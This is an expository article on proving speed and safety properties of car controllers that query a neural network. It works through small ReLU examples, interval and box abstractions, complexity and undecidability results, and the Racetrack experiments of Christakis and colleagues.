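# Verifying car controllers in which a neural network sets the acceleration

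## A controller that asks a neural network how hard to accelerate

A car controller is a program that reads measurements of the car and its surroundings and sends commands to the engine and brakes. In some designs, the program passes the measurements to a neural network and applies the acceleration the network returns. A neural network is a function whose many numerical parameters come from training rather than from a programmer. Verifying such a controller means proving, from a mathematical description of the car, that a specified bad outcome can never occur.

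*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a program sends a neural network the car's direction, its speed and a lidar image, which is a picture of distances that a laser scanner measures around the car. The network returns an acceleration. The goal is to prove that the car's speed never exceeds some bound. The current speed restricts which inputs the network can receive, and the network's output determines the next speed, so bounding the speed requires a bound on the output, and vice versa. Christakis and colleagues therefore analysed the program and the network together.

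### One control cycle

The controller runs a loop. It reads the sensors, passes the readings to the network, applies the acceleration that the network returns, and waits for a short fixed time, called the control period, before starting again. The car keeps moving during this period, but the command stays constant.

Researchers often test their methods on adaptive cruise control, where a network sets the acceleration of a car that follows another. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, includes a version of this problem, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give its details. The control period is 0.1 s. The state, meaning the quantities that describe the system at one moment, consists of six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The plant is the control engineer's word for the physical system under control,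 and here it amounts to equations for how those six numbers change. Position changes at the rate of the speed, and speed at the rate of the acceleration. The acceleration a follows its own rule:

rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001·v²

Here c is the acceleration that the controller commands, v is the speed, and the last term represents air drag. The car reaches the commanded acceleration gradually. Under a steady command, it closes about 86% of the gap between its actual and commanded acceleration in the first second.

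The network has five inputs: the speed the driver chose, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. The car's current acceleration is not an input, so two cars with the same inputs get the same command even if one is still accelerating hard and the other is not.

The closed loop is the controller, network and plant running together, so that each output affects later inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a single map, x_next = f(x, π(x)), where x is the state, π is the network controller and f moves the plant forward by one step. This map determines the whole drive, given a start state and what the car ahead does. Applying it fifty times covers five seconds of cruise control, the full length of the competition's problem.

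### A small network by hand

In that formula f is ordinary physics, and most of the difficulty comes from π. A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

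Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a network small enough to work out on paper. It has an input x₁ between −1 and 1, an input x₂ between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

y = −max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

When x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.7, the first unit's sum is 0.6, which passes through unchanged. The second unit's sum is −0.4, which becomes 0. The output y is −0.6. If y were an acceleration in m/s², the car would brake gently.

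That settles one input. Could this network ever output a positive acceleration, for any input in the allowed range? Each unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off. For any fixed choice of on and off, the max functions disappear and a plain linear formula remains:

| First unit | Second unit | Output y | Inputs that produce this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | x₁ ≤ 0 |
| on | off | −2x₁ | x₁ above 0 but not above x₂ |
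| on | on | −x₁ − x₂ | x₁ above 0 and above x₂ |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | none, since x₁ would have to be at most 0 and yet above x₂ |

In the three cases that can occur, y is zero or negative, so the table proves that the answer is no.

Two units gave four cases. A third unit would give eight, because each case splits again according to whether the new unit is on or off, and N units give up to 2^N. The cruise-control network has five layers of 20 units, so it has up to 2^100 cases, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many to list in a table.

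Verifiers avoid most of this case splitting by first bounding each unit's sum. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, the first unit of the small network is always on and only the second needs two cases. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call a unit unstable when its sum can take either sign over the inputs in question, and only unstable units need splitting. The order of splitting also matters. Suppose the question is whether y can fall to −0.5 or lower. Swisa and Katz point out that a verifier that starts with the first unit can discard the "off" half immediately, because x₁ ≤ 0 forces the second unit off as well, and y is then 0. A verifier that starts with the second unit can discard neither half, since y can fall below −0.5 in both, and in the "off" half the first unit is still undecided. These techniques make verification much faster in practice, but they do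 not remove the worst case. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time on the hardest instances.

### What test drives cannot settle

"The speed never exceeds 30 m/s" (108 km/h) is a safety property. Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing". *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) makes this idea exact by requiring that any run that violates the property does so after a finite time, and that nothing that happens later can repair the violation. For example, a car that reaches 30.1 m/s in the twelfth second has already broken the limit. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, because however long the car has been driving, it may still arrive. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, which is why Christakis and colleagues can count "reaches the goal within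 50 steps" as safety.

No number of clean test drives can prove that the controller always obeys the speed limit, though a single violation disproves it. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can reveal bugs in a program but cannot show that none remain. One of his examples, reproduced in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*, is a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years.

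Unlike the multiplier, which has a finite list of inputs, the cruise-control problem has infinitely many possible starts. The following car can start at any speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s, with the other car anywhere from 79 to 100 m ahead. A single start can also lead to many different paths. In one version of the program that Christakis and colleagues studied, a disturbance may or may not cancel the acceleration at each step, which allows up to 2^50 sequences of disturbances over 50 steps, more than a million billion.

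Nearby starts sometimes lead to nearby drives, so a fine enough grid of tests can be sufficient. How fine it must be depends on how sharply the control loop can react between two grid points, and a guaranteed limit on that must itself be proved. Assuming such a limit without proof is risky with neural networks. Sasaki and colleagues recall the finding by Szegedy and others that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a well-trained network misclassify it.

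Another weakness of simulated drives is that a simulator only approximates the equations of motion. CORA, one of the competition's tools, first simulates random runs to look for a violation. When it finds one, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds, because a simulation alone does not count as proof, even of a failure.

### Soundness and false alarms

A proof has to cover every starting state and every path, so the analyses compute with sets of values instead of single values. An analysis is sound, relative to its model of the car, if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe. Soundness usually comes from over-approximation, which means computing a set that contains every behaviour that can occur in the model and possibly some that cannot. If that set contains no unsafe behaviour, then none can occur in the model.

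A quick way to enclose the output of the small network above is to bound each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y, the second minus the first, lies between −2 and 1. This enclosure is correct, since the true range is −2 to 0, but it includes positive accelerations that the network never produces. Bounding the units separately ignores their shared dependence on x₁. The second unit reaches 1 only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the first unit outputs 2 and y is therefore −1.

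Those bounds would produce a false alarm, a warning about behaviour that cannot happen. Such a result does not mean that the system is unsafe, and Akinwande and colleagues label it "inconclusive". The usual remedy, used in the table, is to split the problem, either by whether a unit is on or off or by dividing the input range, and then compute new bounds for each piece.

Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe the resulting trade-off: precise analyses take a lot of computation, and those that take less leave more true properties unproven. At one extreme, an analysis can use very little computation by assuming that the network might return any acceleration. This is sound, but it makes the speed limit unprovable, because the possible outputs then include full throttle at 30 m/s.

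### Guarantees that do not run out

Following sets of states step by step gives a guarantee only for the steps computed. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such guarantees typically last for seconds, while a cruise controller must be safe however long the trip is.

The standard way around this is to use an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control step preserves. The condition therefore holds after any number of steps. If it also excludes the bad states, the car is safe for a drive of any length.

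A property can be true of every drive and still not be inductive. For example, the condition "the gap to the car ahead is positive" holds when the gap is 1 m and the cars are closing at 20 m/s. But within one control period of 0.1 s the cars close about 2 m, and no command from the network can prevent the crash. Perhaps no drive from a sensible start ever reaches that state, but the condition alone does not exclude it, so the step from "holds before" to "holds after" fails. The proof needs a stronger condition that relates the gap to the closing speed, for instance that the gap exceeds the distance full braking would take. Whether that condition works depends on the network, and finding one that does is often the hard part.

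### Checking the network or proving the loop

Much of the research on neural network verification considers the network alone, without the car. Such an open-loop check examines whether inputs in a given set can produce outputs in a given set. Checking whether the small network can output a positive number was an example. There are separate competitions for the two kinds of verification, with VNN-COMP covering open-loop checks and the ARCH-COMP category covering closed loops.

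A car can break the speed limit even if its network has passed a sensible open-loop check. Suppose the limit is 30 m/s, and someone has proved that the network never commands a positive acceleration at 29.5 m/s or above. In the benchmark's equation, the actual acceleration lags behind the command. If the car reaches 29.5 m/s while still accelerating at 2 m/s², and the network commands zero from then on, as the check permits, the acceleration fades gradually. The car gains about another 0.9 m/s, and its speed peaks near 30.4 m/s. The proof about the network is correct, but it doesn't account for the lag. Teuber and colleagues state the general rule that open-loop analyses alone cannot justify the safety of the whole system, because they ignore the physical feedback.

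If someone has separately proved that every acceleration within certain limits keeps the car safe, with the limits depending on the gap and the closing speed, then it is enough to check that the network stays within those limits, which is an open-loop question. Teuber and colleagues built their method on this, with cruise control as the running example. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) were pessimistic about splitting the problem up, since assumptions about the environment are difficult to obtain in a form that fits with an analysis of the network. They preferred to reason about the closed loop directly, and proved that a simple model car, steered by a neural network at constant speed, never leaves a safe region around a given path.

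## Why a speed limit is hard to prove in this loop

A controller much simpler than the cruise-control benchmark is enough to show the difficulty. Its state is one number, the speed v in m/s. Once a second, the program passes v to a network with a single ReLU unit, which returns the acceleration

a(v) = 2 − 0.5·max(0, v − 24)

The program applies this acceleration for one second, so the next speed is v + a(v). The car can start at any speed from 0 to 20 m/s, and the limit is 30 m/s.

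At speeds up to 24 m/s the unit is off, and the car gains 2 m/s every second. Above 24 m/s the unit is on, and the acceleration shrinks as the speed rises. The next speed is then 0.5v + 14, which is halfway between v and 28. A car that starts at 20 m/s therefore reaches 22, 24, 26, 27, 27.5 and 27.75 m/s in its first six seconds, then approaches 28 without reaching it. Under this controller, a car that is slower than another now is still slower a second later, so cars that start below 20 m/s never catch up with this one. Within each second the speed changes at a constant rate, so it cannot peak between two readings. The limit therefore holds on drives of any length, with 2 m/s to spare.

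This proof is short because a person can read a one-unit network as a formula. A network with hundreds of units is too complex to read this way, and an automatic analysis can't rely on someone understanding the formula. Three obvious analyses fail even on the small example.

### Each half on its own

An analysis of the program alone, which assumes the network can return any value, cannot prove a speed limit, for the reason given earlier. In the worked example, it fails at the first step. Christakis and colleagues had the same problem with Racetrack, a standard test problem in which a program moves a vehicle across a grid map and a network chooses its acceleration. Even their most precise analysis of the program alone could not rule out a crash.

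Suppose the program contains a line that caps the acceleration at 2 m/s². The analysis can use this cap, so its upper bound on the speed rises by 2 m/s per step. The bound reaches 30 m/s after five steps and 32 m/s after six, which is a false alarm because the analysis cannot account for the network reducing the acceleration above 24 m/s.

An analysis of the network alone shows that its largest output, over all possible inputs, is 2. This figure is exact, but it only restates the cap and doesn't bound the speed, because it doesn't limit how long the car accelerates. Without the program, the analysis must also cover inputs that never occur, and over these the network's outputs have no lower limit. At 500 m/s, for instance, the network would command braking at 236 m/s².

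### Both halves together, with plain intervals

The natural fix is to let the two analyses exchange results. The program analysis supplies a range of speeds, the network analysis returns the range of accelerations for those speeds, and the program analysis adds the two ranges to get the next range of speeds. The simplest description of a range is an interval, which has a lower and an upper end. To add two intervals, the program analysis adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together.

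| Step | Speeds that really occur (m/s) | Upper bound, program alone with the cap | Coupled analysis with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 20 | 20 | 0 to 20 |
| 1 | 2 to 22 | 22 | 2 to 22 |
| 2 | 4 to 24 | 24 | 4 to 24 |
| 3 | 6 to 26 | 26 | 6 to 26 |
| 4 | 8 to 27 | 28 | 7 to 28 |
| 5 | 10 to 27.5 | 30 | 7 to 30 |
| 6 | 12 to 27.75 | 32 | 6 to 32 |

The upper bounds are no better than those of the analysis that ignored the network. The error arises between steps 3 and 4. The speeds at step 3 run from 6 to 26, and the network's outputs for those speeds run from 1 to 2, so adding the upper ends gives 26 + 2 = 28. But the network returns 2 only at speeds up to 24, and at 26 it returns 1. The analysis has lost the correlation between the network's input and its output, so it combines the highest speed with an acceleration that the network returns only at lower speeds.

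The program analysis loses precision when it adds speed and acceleration as if they were independent. A better network verifier would not help here, because the range from 1 to 2 is already exact, as is every other acceleration range in this calculation. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) describes the same problem in tools that compute a controller's output range and pass it to a separate analysis of the plant. Each tool's bounds can be tight for its own part, but the combined bounds become loose after a few control steps.

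Continuing the analysis for more steps does not help either. As long as the interval contains any speed of 24 m/s or less, the top acceleration is 2 m/s², and the upper end rises by another 2 m/s. The lower end would have to climb above 24 m/s to stop this, but in the table it has started to fall.

### How feedback enlarges the error

The first error causes a second, in which the lower end of the interval falls. At step 5 the interval extends to 30 m/s, a speed that no car reaches. The network would brake at 1 m/s² at that speed, and the analysis subtracts this from the *lowest* speed in the interval, 7 m/s. By step 9 the lower end is −3 m/s, so the analysis includes cars moving in reverse. By step 6 the real range of speeds has narrowed from 20 m/s wide to 15.75 m/s, while the computed range has widened to 26 m/s.

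Narrowing the range of starting speeds delays the problem only briefly. Suppose the car starts between 19.9 and 20 m/s. Once it is above 24 m/s, a range of speeds of width w gives a range of accelerations of width 0.5w, and adding the two as intervals gives a range of width 1.5w for the next speed. The true width shrinks to 0.5w, because higher speeds get lower accelerations. The computed range grows by half at each step, and its upper bound passes 30 m/s at step 13, which is a false alarm. If the starting range is a thousand times narrower, the false alarm comes at step 30, only seventeen seconds later.

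A general theorem by Zhang and colleagues also gives the factor 1.5. The theorem bounds how far two drives from nearby starts can separate. At every control step, it multiplies the bound by a factor calculated from the steepness of the network and of the equations of motion, which in the worked example is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The calculation ignores the sign of the network's slope, so braking that pulls two speeds together counts the same as acceleration that drives them apart. Such a bound is always valid, but over a long drive it can be far too pessimistic.

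New errors can also enter at every step, from inside the network. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example with a network that keeps a memory z, starting at 0. At each step it receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and replaces z by

max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + z)

Since x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂, the memory always stays at 0. An interval analysis bounds the two inner units separately, which also caused the earlier false alarm for the two-unit network, so its upper bound on z rises to 1, 2, 3 and so on. The analysis can prove "z is at most 2" at step 2 but not at step 3, although nothing in the real system has changed.

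These failures happen because intervals are crude, and more precise descriptions of a range work better. Splitting the speeds into many small boxes reduces the mismatch between speed and acceleration, and linear bounds on the network's output account for acceleration falling as speed rises.

### On/off cases over many steps

An analysis can avoid this loss by treating each on/off case separately, as in the earlier table for the two-unit network. Within one case everything is linear, so the analysis keeps the exact correlation between speed and acceleration. But each control step runs the network again, which adds a new set of on/off choices.

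The worked example has one unit, so over 50 steps it has 2^50 conceivable on/off sequences, but only 11 of them occur. A car that has passed 24 m/s never drops back below it, so the unit switches on once and stays on, and the starting speed determines when. An analysis that establishes this early has few cases left to check. The cruise-control benchmark has 100 units and 50 control steps, so it has 2^5,000 conceivable sequences, a number with about 1,500 digits, and nobody can say in advance how few of them occur.

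Ordinary software around the network can also make a speed limit harder to prove. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) considers a controller that switches between several networks and processes their inputs and outputs, and notes that this logic creates further dependencies from one control step to the next.

Merging cases therefore loses correlation, but keeping them separate multiplies the work. According to Akinwande and colleagues, existing tools face this tradeoff. Tools that push sets of states forward step by step lose too much precision, while those that encode the network and the plant together as one exact constraint problem do not scale to large networks. In their own method, published in September 2026, they try to combine precision with scalability.

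### Is the argument circular?

Any argument that the car obeys its speed limit seems circular. It assumes that the speed is bounded to show that the network returns only safe accelerations, and then concludes from this that the speed is bounded. Whether this is a proof depends on the times at which each statement applies.

Suppose someone shows that if the speed is at most 30 m/s at one step, the network's acceleration keeps it at or below 30 m/s at the next. Since the car starts at 20 m/s or less, whatever the network does, "at most 30 m/s" is then an inductive invariant, and the limit holds at every step by ordinary mathematical induction. The proof isn't circular, because the car would still be within the limit at the step before any first violation, and the one-step result rules out exceeding it at the next.

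The argument fails if both statements concern the same moment. For example, "the speed never exceeds 30 m/s" and "the network never receives a speed above 30 m/s" imply each other, because the network receives the car's speed. If the network always returns 2 m/s², the statements still imply each other, but both become false after five seconds for a car that starts at 20 m/s. Assuming each statement to prove the other would therefore lead to the false conclusion that this car is safe.

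So the mutual dependence of speed and acceleration does not prevent a proof. The hard part is checking a single time step, because plain intervals again lose the correlation between the two. In the worked example, a speed of at most 30 m/s stays at most 30 m/s after one step, but plain intervals cannot confirm this. Given speeds from 0 to 30, they return speeds from −1 to 32. No interval that contains the starting speeds passes this check. The upper end rises unless the network returns zero or less at every speed in the interval, and the network does so only from 28 m/s up.

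### The cost of checking the network alone

Even a single step involves an open-loop check of the network, which is an NP-complete problem. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study the problem in a general form, asking whether some input that meets given linear conditions produces an output that meets others. NP-completeness means that a correct "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem with such certificates can be translated into this one.

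The certificate lists which units are on and which are off. Once these choices are fixed, only linear conditions remain, and standard methods solve those in polynomial time, so the running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Katz and others, who published the result in 2017, had used the offending input itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange objected that an input is a list of real numbers, and nobody had shown that a reasonable number of digits is enough to write one down. Their own proof also supplies this bound, and it shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on/off units. If that number stays below a fixed limit, polynomial time is enough, however many inputs the network has.

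To show that the problem is as hard as any other in its class, the proof turns logical formulas into networks. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y or z" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. If every input is 0 or 1, the network can output "true" exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and no fast general method is known for deciding whether one does. But a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5. If every input is 0.5, each "or" of three terms comes out as 1, and the network outputs "true" even for contradictory formulas. The construction therefore needs extra units that force each input towards 0 or 1. The 2017 version of these units had a flaw, which Katz and others later repaired and Sälzer and Lange repaired in a different way.

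Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard even for a small network with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) strengthens this result by showing that it is hard just to check whether the output of such a network always stays at or below a given threshold. This holds for any threshold and for every region of inputs that is not completely flat.

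Having few inputs makes a controller easier to verify, but only to a limited extent. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider the brute-force method of checking every region of inputs on which the network is linear. A network with d inputs, n units per hidden layer and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions. In the cruise-control benchmark, two of the five inputs are constants, so d = 3, and with five hidden layers of 20 units the formula gives 20^15, or about 3 × 10^19. This is far below the 2^100 on/off combinations of the hidden units, but still too many to check one by one. Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than brute force in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture somewhat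 stronger than P ≠ NP.

They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for a network with a single input if the number of layers may grow. Running a controller in a closed loop for 50 steps is like placing 50 copies of its network in a row, with the plant between them. The result does not carry over directly, because a loop repeats the same layers, while the networks that make the problem hard need not. But it means that one cannot assume a long horizon is easy to verify just because the state consists of only a few numbers.

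These are all worst-case results, and in practice verifiers often do far better.

### Drives without a last step

Hosseini and colleagues prove that when the network and its surroundings are both piecewise linear, a method can in principle always reach the right answer for a fixed number of steps. The on/off choices over all the steps are finite in number, and each combination leaves a linear problem. With a single known start and no disturbances, the question is easy because running the system answers it. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) shows that the version with one start, one target state and a time limit can be solved in polynomial time.

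A speed limit has to hold for however long the car drives, but *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes that the ARCH-COMP tools work within a bounded horizon.

Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by making the control loop simulate a two-counter machine, a primitive computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. They construct a ReLU network that takes the current line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction. The plant only returns these outputs as the next state. The loop therefore reaches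 the "bad" state, the line marked STOP, if and only if the machine stops, and no algorithm can decide whether every such machine ever stops.

The construction needs only whole-number weights, six hidden layers, one starting state and no disturbances, so the difficulty does not come from complicated physics or uncertainty about the start. The problem was already known to be undecidable for sufficiently complex plants, even without a controller. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that a related question is also undecidable, namely whether a linear plant controlled by a ReLU network settles to its resting state from every start.

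The machine's counters can grow without limit, unlike a car's speed, but undecidability does not require unbounded values. Schilling and Zimmermann recall that Siegelmann and Sontag proved undecidability for networks whose units output only values between 0 and 1. These networks store their memory in the digits after the decimal point, which are unlimited in exact real numbers. A car's computer stores only finitely many digits, so a fully digital model is decidable in principle by checking every state. But six 32-bit numbers have 2^192 possible combinations, which is too many to check one by one.

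If the plant is simple enough, an algorithm can check one step, then two, then three, and will eventually find a violation if one exists. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for plants that switch between several linear rules, a class that can express a simplified form of cruise control. If the car is safe, the search never ends. No algorithm can confirm every safe loop, whatever kind of proof it looks for, because running it alongside the search for violations would solve the undecidable problem of whether a loop is safe.

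The worked example has a state of one number and follows one linear rule up to 24 m/s and another above it. In 2023 it was still an open question whether an algorithm can decide, for every system with one number and two such rules, if the system ever reaches a given value. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023) gives an algorithm for systems in which two different states never lead to the same next state. The worked example is one of the easiest of these systems because the car changes rules at most once. For systems with two numbers in the state, the general problem is undecidable.

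These theorems imply that a sound tool for drives of unlimited length must sometimes stop without an answer. The algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues use to check properties of such drives returns true, false or, after a set number of attempts, unknown. None of the theorems rules out a proof for a particular controller, and the hand proof for the worked example covers a drive of any length.

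## Analysing the program and the network together

A tool that looks for such a proof automatically has to run the program on whole sets of values. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is the standard theory for doing this soundly. Christakis and colleagues applied it to both the program and the neural network, exchanging results between the two analyses on every pass through the control loop.

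### How abstract interpretation treats a loop

The first step in an abstract interpretation is to choose an abstract domain, the kind of set used to describe possible values. Intervals are one abstract domain. Polyhedra are another, and can also record linear relations between variables, such as x + y ≤ 10. For each kind of statement, the domain has a rule that takes a set of values before the statement and returns a set that contains every possible value after it. The interval addition in the worked example is one such rule.

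Where two paths through the program meet, the analysis joins their sets of values into the smallest set in the domain that contains both. The join of the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10 is the interval from 0 to 10, which includes 5 although neither path produces that value.

Two paths also meet at the top of a loop, one from the start of the program and one from the end of the previous pass. In the worked example, the car starts at 0 to 20 m/s, and one pass through the loop turns these speeds into 2 to 22 m/s. The join is 0 to 22 m/s. The analysis runs the loop body on this larger interval, joins again, and continues until a pass adds nothing new. The result is a fixpoint, a set that contains all the starting speeds and that the loop never leaves. Such a set is an inductive invariant, so it contains every speed the car can reach after any number of passes.

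The repetition may never stop. With plain intervals, the upper bound in the worked example rises by 2 m/s on every pass. A widening operator forces the repetition to end by replacing a bound that keeps growing with a much larger one, which in the simplest version is infinity. In the worked example, the resulting fixpoint is "the speed can be anything", which is sound but useless. Many analysers then apply a narrowing operator to tighten the result, but this doesn't help here, because a pass through the loop that starts with "any speed" also ends with "any speed".

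### The rule for a network call

An ordinary program analyser has no rule for a line that calls a neural network. One could rewrite the network as ordinary statements, since it consists only of sums and max functions. But Singh and colleagues note that the classical domains for programs, such as polyhedra, work poorly on networks, because networks have many nonlinear assignments and usually no loops.

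Christakis and colleagues therefore combined two specialised tools. Crab analyses compiled C programs, and either DeepSymbol or ERAN analyses the network. When Crab reaches a line that passes some inputs to the network and stores the result in a variable o, it carries out these steps:

1. Project the current facts onto the network's inputs, which means keeping only what they imply about those inputs.
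2. Convert the result into the network analyser's domain.
3. Run the network analyser, which returns a set containing every output the network can produce for these inputs.
4. Forget every fact about the old value of o, because the call overwrites it.
5. Convert the new output bounds back into the program analyser's domain and conjoin them with the remaining facts.

Suppose the analysis in the worked example reaches the call with the facts "speed between 26 and 28, last acceleration between 1 and 2". The projection keeps the speed. For speeds from 26 to 28, the network analyser returns accelerations from 0 to 1. The analysis drops the old acceleration and continues with "speed between 26 and 28, acceleration between 0 and 1". The next line of the program adds the acceleration to the speed, which gives speeds from 26 to 29.

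If the analysis only discards the old value and adds no new bounds, it is the same as analysing the program alone and letting the network return anything. With the full rule, the analyses of the program and the network narrow each other's results on every pass. Once the facts at the top of the loop stop changing, they hold for the program and the network together.

Both network analysers come from research on robustness, which examines whether small changes to an input, such as an image, can change the network's answer. DeepSymbol uses intervals and also tracks linear formulas for the units, which can give tighter ranges. In the two-unit network from the first section, if x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.25, both units are on, and their outputs are 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂. These outputs lie between 1 and 2 and between 0.25 and 1, so subtracting the first interval from the second puts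 y between −1.75 and 0. Subtracting the formulas gives y = −x₁ − x₂, and therefore the exact range, −1.25 to −0.5. ERAN instead encloses each unit's output between linear bounds.

The rule works with any sound analysis that can take a set of inputs and return a set that contains all the outputs.

### Precision lost in the conversions

The conversions in steps 2 and 5 may enlarge a set but never shrink it, so they keep the analysis sound. But they can lose information that the proof needs. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a network that picks a vehicle's next move, which the program stores as a number from 0 to 7. Suppose the network analyser finds that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. A program analyser that uses intervals has to record this as "between 1 and 7", which adds five moves that the network never picks. The numbers are only labels for directions, so any of moves 2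 to 6 may take the vehicle into a wall.

This loss made the proofs fail on their test problem, so they set Crab to use a domain called Boxes, which can store unions of boxes. A box is one interval for each variable, and a union of boxes can record "1 or 7" exactly.

Unions of boxes can also preserve some of the correlation between speed and acceleration that plain intervals lose. To do this, the analysis must apply the rule to each box of speeds separately and keep each box together with its own accelerations. In the worked example, treating the speeds from 24 to 28 m/s as one interval gives accelerations from 0 to 2 and next speeds of up to 30. If the analysis splits the interval at 26, the lower half gives next speeds of up to 28 and the upper half gives next speeds of up to 29, which is closer to the true maximum of 28.

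How narrow must the boxes be to prove the 30 m/s limit? Suppose the analysis cuts the speeds into boxes w m/s wide before each call, starting from the current upper bound U. Above 24 m/s the network returns 14 − 0.5v, so within the top box, from U − w to U, it returns the largest acceleration at the lower end. The analysis adds this acceleration to the highest speed in the box, and the new upper bound is

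U + 14 − 0.5(U − w) = 0.5U + 14 + 0.5w

This is halfway between U and 28 + w. The lower boxes give smaller values, so the bound approaches 28 + w and never passes it. Boxes up to 2 m/s wide are therefore enough to prove that the limit holds, and wider ones fail. With boxes 2.5 m/s wide, for example, the bound passes 30 at step 7, a false alarm.

Even with boxes 2 m/s wide, the repetition does not end. The upper bound goes through 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 29, 29.5 and 29.75 m/s, and keeps getting closer to 30. Widening helps here if it raises the bound to 30 instead of infinity. Many analysers try constants that appear in the program, and the limit is an obvious candidate. One more pass then confirms that speeds from 0 to 30 m/s lead only to speeds in the same range, which proves that the car stays within the limit on drives of any length.

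Fifteen boxes of this width cover the range from 0 to 30 m/s. But the state of the cruise-control benchmark consists of six numbers, and dividing the range of each into fifteen would give more than 11 million boxes. The network analyser would have to run once for each box on every pass.

Well-placed cuts can take far less computation. In the worked example, a single cut at 28 m/s is enough. The network gives accelerations from 0 to 2 for speeds from 0 to 28, and from −1 to 0 for speeds from 28 to 30. In both ranges, the speed stays at or below 30. The cut works because the network switches from accelerating to braking at 28 m/s. A person can see this from the formula, but for a larger network a tool has to search for such cuts.

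### Looking up the map

A second source of imprecision in Christakis and colleagues' test problem was the program's map rather than the network. The program stores the map in an array, a numbered table of values, and looks up whether a cell contains an obstacle. Many analysers save work by describing all the entries of an array with one or a few abstract values. This merges free cells with obstacles, so the analysis may report a crash on an open stretch of road. The compiler adds to the imprecision by turning the two-dimensional map into one long list, which introduces multiplications that are hard to analyse precisely.

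The arrays never change after the program has set them up, so Christakis and colleagues could treat a lookup like a network call and give it its own small analysis. In their example, an array contains 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, with positions numbered from 0. The program reads the entry at some position from 0 to 6, and the analysis has to prove that the entry is below 13. An analysis that describes the whole array by the interval from 0 to 13 cannot prove this. The small analysis looks up each of the seven possible positions and finds the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Converting these values back to an interval gives 0 to 8, which is enough for the proof.

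For the map, the special analysis receives the row and the column separately, which removes the multiplications. But it must list every combination of row and column that the vehicle might occupy, which is practical only when there are few combinations.

### The Racetrack experiments

Christakis and colleagues tested the method on 26 variants of Racetrack. The program is about 400 lines of C and calls a network with 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 units in each hidden layer. The inputs describe the vehicle's position, its velocity and its distances to goals and obstacles. A run lasts at most 50 steps. The analysis tries to prove that the vehicle reaches a goal within that time without crashing. If that fails, it tries to prove only that the vehicle does not crash.

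The variants use three maps: barto-small (12 × 35 cells), barto-big (30 × 33) and ring (45 × 50). They also differ in how well the network was trained, in whether the program simulates a few moves ahead as a safeguard, and in the kind of noise.

With environment noise, the program may set the acceleration to zero instead of applying the network's choice. Christakis and colleagues switch this noise off near obstacles because it could make a crash unavoidable. The network gives each acceleration a confidence value, and the program normally applies the acceleration with the highest value. With network noise, the analysis instead allows every acceleration whose confidence might exceed 25%.

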